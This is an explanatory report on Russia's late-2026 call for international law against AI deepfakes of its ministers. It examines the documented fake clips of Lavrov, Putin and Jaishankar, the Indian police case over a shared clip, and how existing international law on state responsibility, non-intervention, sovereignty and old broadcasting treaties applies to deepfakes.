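# Russia's call for international law to protect against deepfakes

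## What did the Russian Foreign Ministry say?

In late November 2026, a Russian diplomat called for international law to cover artificial intelligence (AI) and protect against deepfakes, complaining that no such protection exists yet. A deepfake is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. The diplomat, Ernest Chernukhin, is deputy director of the Foreign Ministry's department of international information security. He was speaking to the state news agency TASS at a media forum in Smolensk, in western Russia.

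*МИД РФ* (Алешин, 2026), a short report for Vesti, the state broadcaster's news site, quoted Chernukhin on deepfakes "against our minister", meaning Sergey Lavrov, who has run the ministry since 2004. Chernukhin said that such deepfakes certainly have to be fought and that the matter needs regulation under international law, adding, "And there is no such regulation yet."

### What he claimed

The Russian headlines combined several claims, the most general being that international law should extend to AI. Vesti and Парламентская газета's *МИД РФ* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, both paraphrased this claim, and the paraphrase is ambiguous. Vesti wrote in one line that international law must be "applicable" to AI and in another that it must regulate AI. If existing law is applicable, states' current duties cover their use of AI and no new rules need to be drafted, whereas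 regulating AI would probably require new rules.

The claim about Lavrov is much narrower, and the claim of a gap in international law depends on it. In the quotation, "such regulation" refers to rules on deepfakes of a minister. Chernukhin may have meant only that no treaty deals with deepfakes by name, or he may have meant that nothing in international law restrains a government from faking another government's minister. The first could be true without the second, which would make a new treaty look much less urgent. Elsewhere in his remarks to TASS he called deepfakes "unlawful material", which is odd if no law covers them, but this doesn't settle which he meant. He may have had national law in mind, or been using the Russian word, *nepravomerny*, in its looser sense of "illegitimate".

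That phrase comes from a warning about consequences, which Vesti published a few hours before the legal claim. Попов (2026) reported in *В МИД России предупредили о последствиях дипфейков с Лавровым и Захаровой* that, according to Chernukhin, people regularly swap and distort images of Lavrov and of Maria Zakharova, the ministry's spokeswoman. Chernukhin said that advancing technology makes this easier and that it could lead to "very dangerous consequences", but he did not name any. Vesti called the deepfakes Western, and the news site Lenta.ru attributed them to "Western structures" in *В МИД предупредили Запад о последствиях создания дипфейков с Лавровым и Захаровой* (2026). But Chernukhin blames nobody in the sentences that the outlets quoted, and none of the reports identifies a clip or its maker. The one recent case with a named type of suspect fits the accusation against the West badly.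 Three weeks earlier, the authorities in India had opened a case against a lawyer over a fake of Lavrov, according to Москва 24's *В Индии возбудили дело против адвоката за фейк с Лавровым* (2026).

Chernukhin also switched between deepfakes and "fakes", a much broader category. He described a fake as information that someone presents in a maliciously wrong form. In Lenta.ru's paraphrase, this includes attempts to discredit official Russian messages or change their meaning, which do not require AI. A hostile edit of a genuine speech would qualify and, on an uncharitable reading, an unfriendly newspaper summary would too. A law against fakes would be very different from a law against deepfakes, and he did not choose between them.

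Chernukhin used deepfakes to illustrate a larger subject, AI security, which he described as new to the political agenda. Парламентская газета quoted him setting aside the question of how to use AI and asking who will provide its security, what access to it will look like and how states will obtain the technology. The Russian word *bezopasnost* covers both safety and security, but his questions are closer to power between states than to keeping an AI system from doing harm. That focus suits his department, which deals with "international information security". Russian diplomats use this term for security against both attacks on computer systems and harmful content, so it covers both a hacked ministry and a false video of its minister.

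The coverage reports no draft text, no definition of a deepfake and no penalty. Chernukhin did not say whether he wanted a treaty, or whether the rule should bind governments or the individuals who make the clips. The missing definition is the most awkward omission, because Russian specialists had already pointed to the problem. *Deepfakes as a Challenge to International Information Security* (2026), the National Association for International Information Security's account of a Russian expert seminar on 18 May, reports that the association's president, B.N. Miroshnikov, attributed the difficulty of countering deepfakes partly to the lack of a common understanding of what one is.

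### When he spoke

Chernukhin probably made the statement before 26 November, the date given by Парламентская газета, because Vesti first reported it at 00:50 that morning and Lenta.ru followed at 01:04. *В МИД России предупредили об опасности дипфейков с Лавровым и Захаровой* (2026), a 04:15 report on the tabloid site Life.ru, quotes him slightly more fully. In it, he tells TASS that he "already spoke at the forum" about the deepfakes, so his talk came before the interview, which took place before 00:50.

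The forum, the ninth in a series on journalistic freedom, human rights, new technology and international information security, seems to have been over by then. Известия's *В Смоленске прошел IX международный Медиафорум* (2026), a press release on the website of a national daily, went up at 12:38 on 25 November and reported the event in the past tense. Chernukhin therefore spoke on 25 November at the latest, and 26 November is the date of the coverage. Vesti linked its two reports to separate TASS items, one for the warning and one for the call for regulation, so a single set of remarks looks like two announcements.

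### How people make deepfakes

The word "deepfake" combines "fake" with "deep learning", the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. An older face-swapping technique shows the principle. It uses two kinds of network: an encoder, which learns to compress a picture of a face into a short code, and a decoder, which learns to rebuild the picture from that code. The maker trains one encoder on pictures of two people, say an actor and a politician, but trains a separate decoder for each person. The shared encoder learns what the two sets of pictures have in common, such as the angle of the head, the expression and the light, while each decoder learns one person's looks. The maker then encodes a frame of the actor and rebuilds it with the politician's decoder, which produces the politician's face with the actor's expression. Repeating this for every frame produces a video.

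Many newer tools instead use diffusion models, which are trained to remove random noise from images a little at a time. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by a written description or a reference photograph. Related models do the same for video. Voices are even easier to imitate, because a model trained on many speakers needs only a short recording to copy a new speaker's pitch and accent. It can then read out any text in that voice, while another program redraws the mouth to match.

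A foreign minister is easy to deepfake because years of well-lit footage and clear speech recordings are publicly available. Zakharova estimated that almost anyone can now make a convincing fake with a free AI model on a phone, Life.ru reported.

### How international law binds states

International law has no parliament, so states make most of its rules themselves, in one of two ways. One is a treaty, a written agreement that binds only the states that join it. Governments negotiate a text, sign it and then ratify it, often after a vote at home. Any treaty against deepfakes would be seriously limited because the governments most likely to make them could decline to join.

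Customary international law consists of rules that bind states, even without a signed treaty, because states consistently follow them and accept them as law. In 2002, for example, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, relied on custom when it held that a serving foreign minister is immune from the criminal courts of other countries. Custom binds nearly every state. The usual exception is a state that persistently objected while the rule was forming. Custom is hard to prove, because a lawyer has to show both what governments do and that they do it out of a sense of legal duty. Deepfakes are so new that there is little state practice on them.

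The absence of the word "deepfake" from treaties would not by itself prove Chernukhin right, because a general rule can apply to a new tool without mentioning it. The UN Charter's ban on the use of force, for example, covers weapons invented after states wrote it in 1945.

A General Assembly resolution is weaker than either. UN member states vote on it, and it expresses a position but does not in general bind them (decisions on the UN's own budget are an exception). Negotiators still borrow wording from resolutions for treaties, and a court may take a resolution with overwhelming support as evidence that states accept a customary rule. Other UN bodies adopt texts of similar force, such as the 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. Under that recommendation, AI systems should be used no further than a legitimate aim requires.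 *Международные механизмы противодействия дипфейкам* (Карасев, 2026), a set of slides by a researcher at the Russian Academy of Sciences, lists the recommendation among the international mechanisms against deepfakes and marks it as non-binding.

### How much the remark weighs

Chernukhin's remark creates no rule and does not commit Russia to anything. The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, concluded in 2006 that a public declaration can bind a state only if its terms are clear and specific and the speaker has the power to commit the state. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers have that power automatically. Other officials may have it within their own field if the state has authorised them. A deputy director's remark to a news agency at a media forum is far from meeting these conditions. Парламентская газета calls him the director halfway through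 its report, which contradicts its own opening paragraph.

Other governments would take more notice of a formal note, a diplomatic letter in which one government sets out its position to another or to the UN. The ministry approves every word of it, and the recipient can reply. A speech by Lavrov would carry the government's authority, and lawyers could later cite it as evidence of what Russia accepts as law. A draft treaty commits a government most, because it has to specify definitions, duties and exceptions, which other states can then amend or reject line by line.

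The ministry later moved in the direction Chernukhin's remark had suggested. On 4 December, Russia proposed that UN talks in January take up criminal liability for the malicious use of AI, according to РИА Новости's *Россия предложила ООН установить ответственность за создание дипфейков* (2026). Pyotr Ilyichev, a department director, made the proposal at a session of the UN's crime prevention commission, according to Lenta.ru's *Россия призвала ООН наказывать за дипфейки* (2026).

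### The ministry's other statements

Zakharova had been raising the subject for more than a year. At a meeting of Asia-Pacific news agencies in St Petersburg in 2025, she called the spread of deepfakes "informational barbarism" and urged international cooperation against it, TASS reported. She said she had no clear answer on whether humanity is capable of responding to such attacks. On 2 September 2026, at an economic forum in Vladivostok, she told a story about Lavrov sending her a deepfake of himself, according to the state agency RIA Novosti's *Захарова рассказала про дипфейки с изображением Лаврова* (2026).

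Zakharova's statement of 28 September was more combative. The ministry published it on its website for the International Day for Universal Access to Information, and Ананьева (2026), in *МИД РФ*, summarised it for Vesti. Zakharova described an "avalanche of fakes", some of them made by AI, spreading through internet platforms controlled by Western technology companies. She accused the West, Ukraine, Moldova and the Baltic states of planting disinformation to attack media pluralism and free expression. She said they make fakes quickly, promote them through "obedient" mainstream media and meanwhile cut off access to eyewitnesses and other interpretations. AI is a minor part of this account. She objects mainly to who controls the channels, and she presents Russia as being on the side of free speech, a position that will be hard to reconcile with a broad international ban on fakes.

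By 9 October she was offering help, telling the state outlet Sputnik that Russia's experience in fighting deepfakes and AI-driven fraud could benefit the countries of the Global South. She was speaking at a digital forum in Moscow of which Sputnik was the main media partner. Sputnik's *Russia Ready to Share Experience Fighting Deepfakes With Global South* (2026) reports that she cited a Russian fact-checking association that has expanded abroad. She also cited a report of 17 September in which Russian researchers, using material from foreign journalists and fact-checkers, disputed accounts of events in Bucha, near Kyiv. UN human rights investigators documented the killing of dozens of civilians there by Russian forces in 2022. The ministry's use of the phrase "fighting fakes" thus extends to disputing evidence of that kind, and governments that accept the offer would be getting more than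 software for spotting synthetic video.

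## Which deepfakes of Russian officials are known?

Chernukhin gave no example of the Lavrov fakes he complained about, but one had made the news in India three weeks earlier. It is unusually well documented because two governments denied it and the police opened a criminal case.

### The Indian case

On 1 November 2026, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, spoke to reporters in Atlanta about a meeting of foreign ministers from the G20 group of large economies. He said India had talked with Russia, Ukraine and European governments about sparing merchant ships, restoring grain exports and stopping attacks on energy sites. Within three days, Indian social media users were sharing clips in which Lavrov seemed to tell India to mind its own business.

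Prashant Bhushan, a Supreme Court lawyer in India, shared a deepfake of Russian foreign minister Sergei Lavrov on X. In it Lavrov seemed to criticise India over its internal affairs and oil purchases, according to webindia123's *Delhi Police registers FIR over doctored video of Russian FM* (2026), an ANI news agency story. Bhushan called the supposed exchange a "tight slap" against the Indian government. On Tuesday 3 November the foreign ministry's fact-checking unit responded with a "Fake Alert!!!", and the Russian Embassy also rejected the remarks. Bhushan made his name in cases about human rights and the independence of the courts, according to Профиль's *В Индии возбудили дело против адвоката за дипфейк с Лавровым* (2026). In 2020 the Supreme Court fined him one rupee for contempt over two tweets.

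Delhi Police said that on 3 November, while "cyber patrolling" (monitoring social media), its officers saw a post from another X account claiming that Bhushan had shared a doctored video. The Russian business daily Коммерсантъ gave a slightly different sequence in *На адвоката в Индии завели уголовное дело из-за поддельного видео с Лавровым* (2026), reporting that the inquiry began after the foreign ministry's denial. Both versions may be true, since everything happened within about a day.

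By the next morning the police had registered FIR No. 263/26. An FIR, or first information report, is the document with which Indian police open an investigation. It records an allegation, and prosecutors may never bring a charge. The police cited four sections of the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, India's criminal code since 2024, and one section of its Information Technology Act:

- section 336(4), forgery meant to harm someone's reputation;
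- section 353(1)(c), public mischief, which covers false statements likely to incite one community to commit offences against another;
- section 356, defamation;
- section 340(2), using a forged document or electronic record as if it were genuine;
- section 66C of the Information Technology Act, identity theft, which covers the dishonest use of another person's password, electronic signature or other "unique identification feature".

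None of these offences depends on how the forger made the video, so the police could open a case without a law on deepfakes. Section 340(2) could cover a person who shared the clip, but only if that person knew or had reason to believe it was forged. Bhushan's triumphant post reads as if he thought the clip was real, which would make that hard to prove. The public mischief section fits poorly, because it is not obvious which Indian communities a Russian minister's fake rude remarks would set against each other.

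Москва 24 reported that the police were still investigating on 5 November, the latest known status. No charge, court hearing or reply from Bhushan has turned up in the coverage.

### How the clip was made, and by whom

Indian government fact-checkers found that the clip was digitally altered and contained "fabricated audio and captions", webindia123 reported. That description leaves some doubt about whether AI was used, because a person can add false captions to a genuine speech with ordinary editing software, and an impressionist can supply a false voice. The Indian news site Prabhasakshi nonetheless called the clip an AI fake in a Hindi report of 4 November 2026, and Коммерсантъ called it a deepfake.

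The best support for them comes from *Fact-Check* (Anika K, 2026), an article for the Indian news site The Quint. K examined a Lavrov clip that was going viral that week and concluded that someone had altered it with AI. In the clip, Lavrov seemed to say that trade with Russia does not entitle India "to interfere in our foreign policy", and that India is neither an ally nor a superpower whose advice Russia would follow. This may be the clip that Bhushan shared, or another from the same batch. Both concern trade and interference, but the lines K quoted do not mention oil. The most likely explanation for Bhushan's clip is therefore a cloned voice laid over real footage of Lavrov, though nobody has published a technical analysis that settles the question.

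Nobody has identified the maker either. The police allege only that Bhushan's account shared the video. The headline of Russian television channel Пятый канал's *Против адвоката сгенерировавшего ИИ-ролик с Лавровым возбудили дело* (2026) described Bhushan as the lawyer who "generated" the clip, but the channel's own summary said he was suspected of publishing it. The difference matters because someone who shared the video may have been fooled by it.

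### The clip that Lavrov sent to Zakharova

Two months before the Indian case, Zakharova told the forum in Vladivostok about a fake video of Lavrov. РИА Новости quoted her as saying that Lavrov had phoned her about two years earlier, when such clips were only starting to spread widely, and said he had sent her a video. She told him that it was a fake, and he replied, "I also thought that it wasn't me."

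Zakharova's story puts a deepfake of Lavrov in circulation by about 2024. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but it is an official's anecdote, told on stage long afterwards. She did not describe what the fake Lavrov said, where the clip appeared or who made it, so nobody outside the ministry can check the story. A second report, Life.ru's *«Вроде я, но не я»* (2026), covers the same talk and adds no independent evidence. It does include her further remark that people who appear in such videos are now unsure themselves whether the footage is genuine.

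Lavrov can check a deepfake of himself against his memory and the Foreign Ministry's records of his speeches. Other viewers have to rely on the ministry's word or find the original footage.

### Fakes of Vladimir Putin

People have made far more fakes of President Putin, and for a wider range of purposes. In the most serious case, on 5 June 2023, radio and television stations in the Belgorod, Voronezh and Rostov regions, which all border Ukraine, carried a fake emergency address. In it, Putin appeared to say that Ukrainian troops had invaded three Russian regions, declare martial law there, tell residents to evacuate and promise a general mobilisation.

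Putin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said there had been no such address and hackers had broken into the broadcasts. Journalists widely called it a deepfake, although an impressionist or a splice of old recordings could also have produced the sound. Nobody has publicly established who the hackers were. Ukraine, or the Russians fighting on its side, had an obvious motive, because armed groups were raiding Belgorod region from Ukraine at the time. That is weak evidence, though, because many volunteer hackers were also active in the war.

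In March 2022, three weeks into the full-scale invasion, social media users shared a cruder fake video of Putin announcing peace with Ukraine. Fact-checkers matched the footage to a genuine address he gave on 21 February, before the invasion began. The fake's maker is also unknown.

The makers of some other deepfakes have identified themselves. In 2020 RepresentUs, an American campaign group, produced adverts in which deepfakes of Putin and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong-un, told Americans that they were wrecking their democracy without foreign help. The adverts ended by disclosing that the footage was not real. The Polish director Patryk Vega used AI to put Putin's face on an actor for a feature film released in 2025. In December 2023 a Russian student used a deepfake of Putin to ask him, during his annual televised phone-in, whether he had many body doubles. Putin answered that only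 one person should look like him and speak with his voice, and that this would be Putin himself.

These examples differ so much that counting them together would be misleading. The student, the film-maker and the campaign group wanted the audience to know it was watching an imitation, whereas the hackers of 2023 needed their listeners to think the fake was real. A rule aimed at the technique would apply to all of them unless it exempted disclosed fakes.

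### Are the fakes of Lavrov and Zakharova Western?

Vesti and Lenta.ru said the fakes of Lavrov and Zakharova came from the West when they reported Chernukhin's warning, but they published no evidence for this. An investigator would normally trace a clip's origin by finding the account that first posted it and asking the platform for its registration details and internet addresses. Payment records from the company whose AI tool produced the voice could also help. Without those records, a platform or research group might still link the account to a larger network whose operators it had already identified. The ministry has not offered any evidence of this kind either.

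The Indian clip does not support the label. Its only named suspect is Indian, and he used it to attack the Indian government. A Westerner could still have made the clip and left Indians to spread it. But many others would also have liked India and Russia to fall out, and some people make political fakes simply because outrage attracts viewers.

Zakharova has said that anybody with a phone and a free AI model can produce a convincing deepfake of Lavrov. If so, the quality and subject of a fake are weak evidence of where it came from, which makes the attribution harder to defend. For the fakes of Zakharova herself, there is no clip to examine.

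RepresentUs and Vega, both Western, openly made deepfakes of Putin for works about him. These works do not show that Western governments or "structures" are secretly impersonating Lavrov. On the published evidence, the Western origin of the Lavrov deepfakes is an accusation by the Russian media and should not guide the design of an international rule.

### What a false minister can do

A foreign minister is an attractive target because the minister can commit the state, so other governments study the minister's remarks for changes of policy. A forged promise commits nobody, but before the forgery is discovered, a government may answer a fake insult with a real one, or investors may sell. The subject was well chosen in the Indian case because India has been one of the largest buyers of Russian oil since 2022, and a Russian minister who appeared to despise India would have embarrassed the politicians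 who defend those purchases.

The evidence of forgery is better for a fake clip of Jaishankar from the same week. In it, he seems disappointed that a Russian minister answered his call for peace by saying India should first settle its own conflict with China. In the version that the newspaper Mathrubhumi checked for *Fake claims of Russian minister mocking S.Jaishankar* (2026), the minister's jibe mentioned a Chinese advance of 25 to 30 kilometres. Mathrubhumi traced the images to ANI's footage of Jaishankar's real remarks in Atlanta, in which he mentions no sarcastic reply. When the newspaper ran the clip through AI detectors, Hiya's voice detector flagged the audio, six detectors on the DeepFake-O-Meter platform flagged the clip, and Hive's tool put the likelihood of AI-generated speech at 99.4 percent.

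The original footage is the strongest part of this evidence because it has the same pictures but different words, which leaves little doubt that the audio was changed. Detectors help mainly with whether AI produced the voice, but they give estimates and can be wrong, especially about sound that social media platforms have compressed.

In the two fake clips, Jaishankar seemed to complain of a Russian snub and Lavrov seemed to deliver one, so a viewer who doubted either clip could find apparent confirmation in the other. Both clips were based on a real conversation between India and Russia. Because they fit together, the same author may have made both, though that is only a guess.

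The clips did little visible damage to relations between the two governments. Пятый канал reported that the Lavrov video could have provoked a scandal between India and Russia, but the Indian foreign ministry and the Russian Embassy denied it almost at once. The two governments are on good terms and had good reason to accept each other's word. Residents of Belgorod region who heard the fake Putin in 2023 were in a much worse position, because there was fighting nearby and they had perhaps minutes to decide whether to leave.

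Faked private messages are harder to expose than viral clips because the public never sees them. In June 2025, an impostor posing as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least five people on the messaging app Signal, including three foreign ministers. The impostor used AI to imitate Rubio's voice and writing style, and left voicemails for at least two of them. In July, the State Department warned its diplomats by cable, and officials said the attempts had failed. If one had succeeded, a foreign minister might have revealed a negotiating position to a stranger.

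An official denial doesn't prove that a recording is fake, because a ministry could deny a genuine but embarrassing recording in the same way. In its alert, as quoted by webindia123, the Indian ministry called the Lavrov video fake but offered no proof. The Russian government agreed, which supports the claim but doesn't settle it, since Russia would also have wanted to disown a genuine insult. Anyone could, however, compare the fake Jaishankar clip with ANI's original.

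## Does international law already restrict deepfakes?

Chernukhin is right if he means that no treaty specifically mentions deepfakes of foreign ministers. If he means that nothing in international law restrains a government from faking another government's minister, his claim conflicts with Russia's own record. In 2013 a UN group of government experts, including one from Russia, agreed that international law, and the UN Charter in particular, applies to states' use of information technology, which would include anything a state makes with AI software. Whether a general rule forbids a deepfake of a minister depends mostly on who made it and why.

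### When a deepfake counts as a state's act

Most of the relevant rules bind only states, so a government that objects to a deepfake must first identify another state as responsible. The rules of state responsibility determine when an act is attributable to a state and what that state then owes. The International Law Commission (2001) set them out in 59 articles. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat most of them as customary international law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act only if the conduct is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. A state is therefore not responsible for a deepfake made by its intelligence service if the deepfake breaches no obligation, or for a damaging one made by a private person if that person's conduct is not attributable to it.

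Article 4 attributes to a state the conduct of all its organs, whatever their rank or function, including intelligence services and ministry press offices. Under Article 7, the state remains responsible even if its officers exceeded their authority or disobeyed instructions, provided they were acting in their official capacity. A government therefore can't avoid responsibility for a deepfake by calling it a rogue operation, but an officer who makes one at home as a joke is acting privately.

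Under Article 8, the conduct of people outside the government counts as the state's if they carried it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), in which Nicaragua sued over American support for the contras, rebels who were fighting its left-wing government. The International Court of Justice held the United States responsible for financing, training and arming the contras, but not for the rebels' own acts, because their general dependence on the United States was not enough to attribute those acts to it.

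A UN criminal tribunal later used a looser test, "overall control", for armed groups in the former Yugoslavia. The International Law Commission pointed out that the tribunal was trying individuals and deciding a different legal question, and in 2007 the International Court of Justice kept its stricter test. A government that pays a troll farm is therefore not automatically responsible for every clip the farm produces. It is responsible if one of its officials orders the clip of the fake minister, but evidence of such an order is hard to get.

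Under Article 11, a private act also counts as an act of the state if the state acknowledges and adopts it as its own. A ministry that reposts a stranger's deepfake probably has not adopted its creation, since the ministry would be presenting the footage as real rather than claiming to have made it. The ministry's reposting is still an act of the state under Article 4.

These rules do not cover many of the people who make political fakes. In *From Non-Intervention to Positive Obligations*, Bayer (2025) calls this mismatch structural, because international law concentrates on states while the most disruptive political influence often comes from entities with no governmental authority. Most of these entities are subject mainly to national law.

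### Non-intervention and the coercion test

The rule of non-intervention forbids a state from coercing another in matters the other is free to decide for itself. It is part of customary law, so it binds all states, including Russia and India, even if they have not signed a treaty. In the Nicaragua case, the International Court of Justice held that a prohibited intervention must concern one of these free choices, such as a state's political system or "the formulation of foreign policy". It must also use coercion, which the Court called the very essence of a prohibited intervention.

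A deepfake of a foreign minister easily meets the first element. The second, coercion, is much harder to meet. The Court's obvious cases of coercion were military action and support for armed rebels. The United States had also stopped aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90 percent and imposed a trade embargo, but the Court declined to treat these measures as a breach of the rule. An embarrassing video is therefore unlikely to breach it either.

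Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, considered whether deepfakes could be unlawful intervention in the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare* (2022). His example was a reported Russian plan, before the invasion of February 2022, to film a fake Ukrainian attack. Nasu thought this could have been an unlawful intervention if Russia had designed it to force Ukraine to change its national policy. If Russia had wanted only to win support at home or stir up dissent in Ukraine, its illegality would have been less clear. States have always spread falsehoods about each other and have generally treated this as non-coercive interference.

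Some lawyers want a broader definition of coercion. Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, distinguished two kinds in a 2023 article. One is extortion, in which a state threatens harm unless the victim changes its policy. The other takes away the victim's control over the matter, for example by altering the vote count in an election. The R Street Institute, an American think tank, argues that the rule should cover strategic covert deception because it subverts a state's free will. This argument has some merit, because a government that believes a fake, unlike one facing an open threat, doesn't know there is anything to resist.

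Austria considers it a prohibited intervention if one state spreads disinformation about another government's supposed corruption and the campaign eventually forces that government to resign. *International law and the challenge of disinformation* (Smulders, 2026) quotes this example from the Austrian government's position paper of April 2024. Such a campaign could easily involve deepfakes. But the example describes a large campaign that brings down a government, and a single rude clip that two embassies deny by the next morning falls far short of that.

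There are good reasons to doubt that the wider reading is already law. It would outlaw much of what intelligence services do, which counts against it being customary law. Benincasa (2023) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law* that states had never directly alleged a violation of international law in response to foreign disinformation. Even on elections, where a breach is easiest to argue, scholars differ significantly over whether the rule is suitable, as Lipovský (2024) observed in *Suitability of the Principle of Non-Intervention to Regulate Cyber Information Operations*. Nasu noted that the threat from deepfakes is so diffuse that their link to any coercive effect is tenuous.

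In its 1981 declaration on non-interference, the UN General Assembly told states to abstain from "any defamatory campaign, vilification or hostile propaganda". That wording would fit the fake minister almost perfectly, and Smulders traces the declaration back through similar ones of 1965 and 1976. However, the 1981 declaration is only a resolution, and most Western governments voted against it, so it is poor evidence of a custom that binds them. In the Nicaragua case, the Court relied instead on a 1970 declaration that states had adopted without a vote. The Court also doubted that customary law contains any general duty to refrain from unfriendly acts, so a complaint has to show more than that faking a minister's insult is unfriendly.

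### Sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its territory and its own affairs. Governments disagree about whether it is a separate rule that a state can break through an online operation. The British government has said since 2018 that it is a principle behind other rules. On this view, an online operation that falls short of intervention is not unlawful merely because it infringes sovereignty. France, Germany, Austria and the African Union, among others, treat sovereignty as a rule in its own right.

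The dispute over whether sovereignty and non-intervention are separate rules matters for deepfakes because a breach of sovereignty does not require coercion. Smulders argues for keeping the rules separate. An unlawful intervention always violates both, but an operation without coercive intent may violate only sovereignty.

The usual guide to what violates another state's sovereignty is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study of cyber operations by legal experts working with a NATO-accredited centre in Estonia. It proposes that a state can do this either by infringing the other's territorial integrity, for instance by damaging equipment there, or by interfering with or usurping an inherently governmental function. A deepfake normally damages nothing, so only the second ground could apply. The manual's examples of such functions include the effective conduct of diplomacy.

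A foreign minister speaks for the state, so a foreign intelligence service that fabricates the minister's statements arguably usurps a function that belongs to that state alone. Smulders describes a similar tactic, listing false attribution, including forged official documents and the impersonation of state agencies, as a distinguishing feature of "subversive disinformation". Smulders also counts lasting distrust of anything a government says among the greatest long-term risks.

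A weakness of the usurpation argument is that a fake minister's speech has no legal effect, so whoever fakes it isn't exercising a power that belongs to the state, as foreign police would be if they made an arrest there. The Tallinn experts also thought that propaganda does not generally violate sovereignty. The interference argument may be better if the ministry can show that the fake disrupted its work. A cancelled summit would be good evidence, but a few hours of issuing denials probably wouldn't be. Smulders wants a reading of the law that gives more weight to the deceiver's behaviour, but accepts that the prevailing view is more conservative.

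### The duty to stop harm from one's own territory

A state that makes no deepfakes may still have a duty to act against people who make them on its territory. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel. The Court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. It held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for acts contrary to other states' rights. Lawyers call this duty due diligence, and a government meets it by making a reasonable effort to prevent such acts, even if the effort fails.

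A government therefore has a duty to stop a deepfake operation on its territory only if it knows about the operation, has some practical means of stopping it, and the fake violates a right of another state. The last condition limits the duty most. If insulting a foreign minister were enough, every government would have to suppress its own citizens' abuse of foreign politicians. A private forger who makes a minister look rude may have wronged the minister, but it is not obvious which right of the minister's state he has violated.

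Governments also disagree about whether the duty binds them online. The UN's government experts included a version of it in 2015, but as a voluntary norm that states "should" follow. The United States and Israel have questioned whether there is enough state practice to show that a binding rule exists in this field.

### Two old treaties on false news

The League of Nations' 1936 convention on broadcasting and peace, which addressed lies spread across borders, is probably the closest treaty to the rule Chernukhin wants. Russia is a party to it.

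Under Article 3, each state must prohibit, and stop without delay, any transmission on its territory that is likely to harm "good international understanding" through statements that the broadcasters know, or ought to know, are incorrect. It must also ensure that such statements are corrected as soon as possible, even if the error is discovered only after the broadcast. Article 1 covers broadcasts that incite people to endanger another member's internal order or security, and Article 2 covers incitement to war. The duties apply to private stations as well as state ones. A television broadcast of a deepfake showing Lavrov insulting India would meet the test in Article 3 if the channel's editors should have spotted the forgery.

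The Soviet Union signed the League of Nations convention in 1936 but ratified it only on 3 February 1983, according to the UN's status list, and Russia remains a party. India ratified it in 1937, so both countries in the Lavrov case have these duties towards each other. Chernukhin did not mention that Russia's duties also apply to its own television channels.

The treaty has three serious limits. It was written for radio, and a post on X is hard to describe as a broadcast, although a lawyer might argue that a channel's live stream is one. The Soviet Union rejected the article under which one party could take another to court or arbitration, so nobody can sue Russia under the treaty without its consent. It also declared that it could take any measures to preserve its interests. The British government replied that it did not accept the reservation on disputes, and noted the UN's understanding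 that the declaration did not change the treaty's legal effect.

The third limit is membership in the convention, which asks governments to stop false broadcasts. The Netherlands denounced it in 1982, France in 1984, and Australia and the United Kingdom in 1985. France said its new broadcasting law did not seem compatible with the treaty. In roughly the same years, the Soviet Union and several of its allies joined, including Hungary, East Germany and Mongolia. These governments already controlled their broadcasters. The United States, China and Ukraine are not listed as parties.

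The United Nations' *Convention on the International Right of Correction* opened for signature in 1953 and has been in force since 1962. If a state considers a news report false and capable of harming its foreign relations or its "national prestige or dignity", it may send its own version of the facts to a member state where the report appeared. The receiving state must pass the correction to news organisations within five clear days, whatever it thinks of the facts, but they don't have to publish it. If the state fails to do so, the complaining state can ask the UN Secretary-General, who must publicise the correction within ten days.

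This procedure would apply to a news agency that reported a deepfake as genuine. It would not apply to the deepfake itself on social media, because the convention covers only dispatches from news organisations and their correspondents. It is also slow by today's standards, since the Indian ministry and the Russian Embassy both disowned the Lavrov clip far more quickly than the convention requires. Only about twenty states have joined, and Russia does not seem to be one of them.

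The Convention on the International Right of Correction stops short of penalties for false reports. Its preamble says it was not practicable at the time to set up an international procedure for verifying reports that might lead to such penalties. Even without them, the convention passed the UN General Assembly only narrowly in December 1952, by 25 votes to 22 with 10 abstentions. Anybody who proposes to punish deepfakes internationally has to explain how to solve the same verification problem. AI detectors may help, but they can't decide whether a quotation is fair.

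### Ministers' immunity and dignity

A serving foreign minister's immunity protects against arrest and prosecution by foreign authorities, so it does not stop anyone from making a deepfake of the minister.

A better argument is that states must protect diplomats' dignity. Article 29 of the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961) requires a host country to treat foreign diplomats with due respect and take all appropriate steps to prevent attacks on their person, freedom or dignity. Russia could invoke it if Indian officials made a deepfake of the Russian ambassador in Delhi. Russia might also invoke it if the officials ignored a deepfake made by a private person, though the host has a lot of discretion over which steps are "appropriate", and those steps must be compatible with free speech. The article does not cover a minister in Moscow or Zakharova at her press briefings.

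In 2008 the International Court of Justice extended the idea to visiting heads of state. Djibouti had complained that, while its president was in France, someone leaked to the press a French judge's summons for him to testify. The Court said that France could have breached its obligations if its authorities had passed confidential papers to the media, but found no proof that they had. By this reasoning, a host government that circulated a deepfake of a visiting president could also breach its obligations. It is less certain that a visiting foreign minister has the same protection, and the argument is weak outside a visit.

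European human rights law has moved away from special protection for foreign leaders. In 2002 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against France for convicting *Le Monde* of insulting the king of Morocco. The Court objected to a law that gave foreign heads of state more protection from criticism than ordinary people had.

### Deepfakes in war

The law of armed conflict allows much deception. Article 37 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) permits misinformation as a ruse, like camouflage or a dummy tank, but prohibits perfidy. Perfidy means killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by making him believe that the law of war protects him, or obliges him to protect others, while intending to betray that belief.

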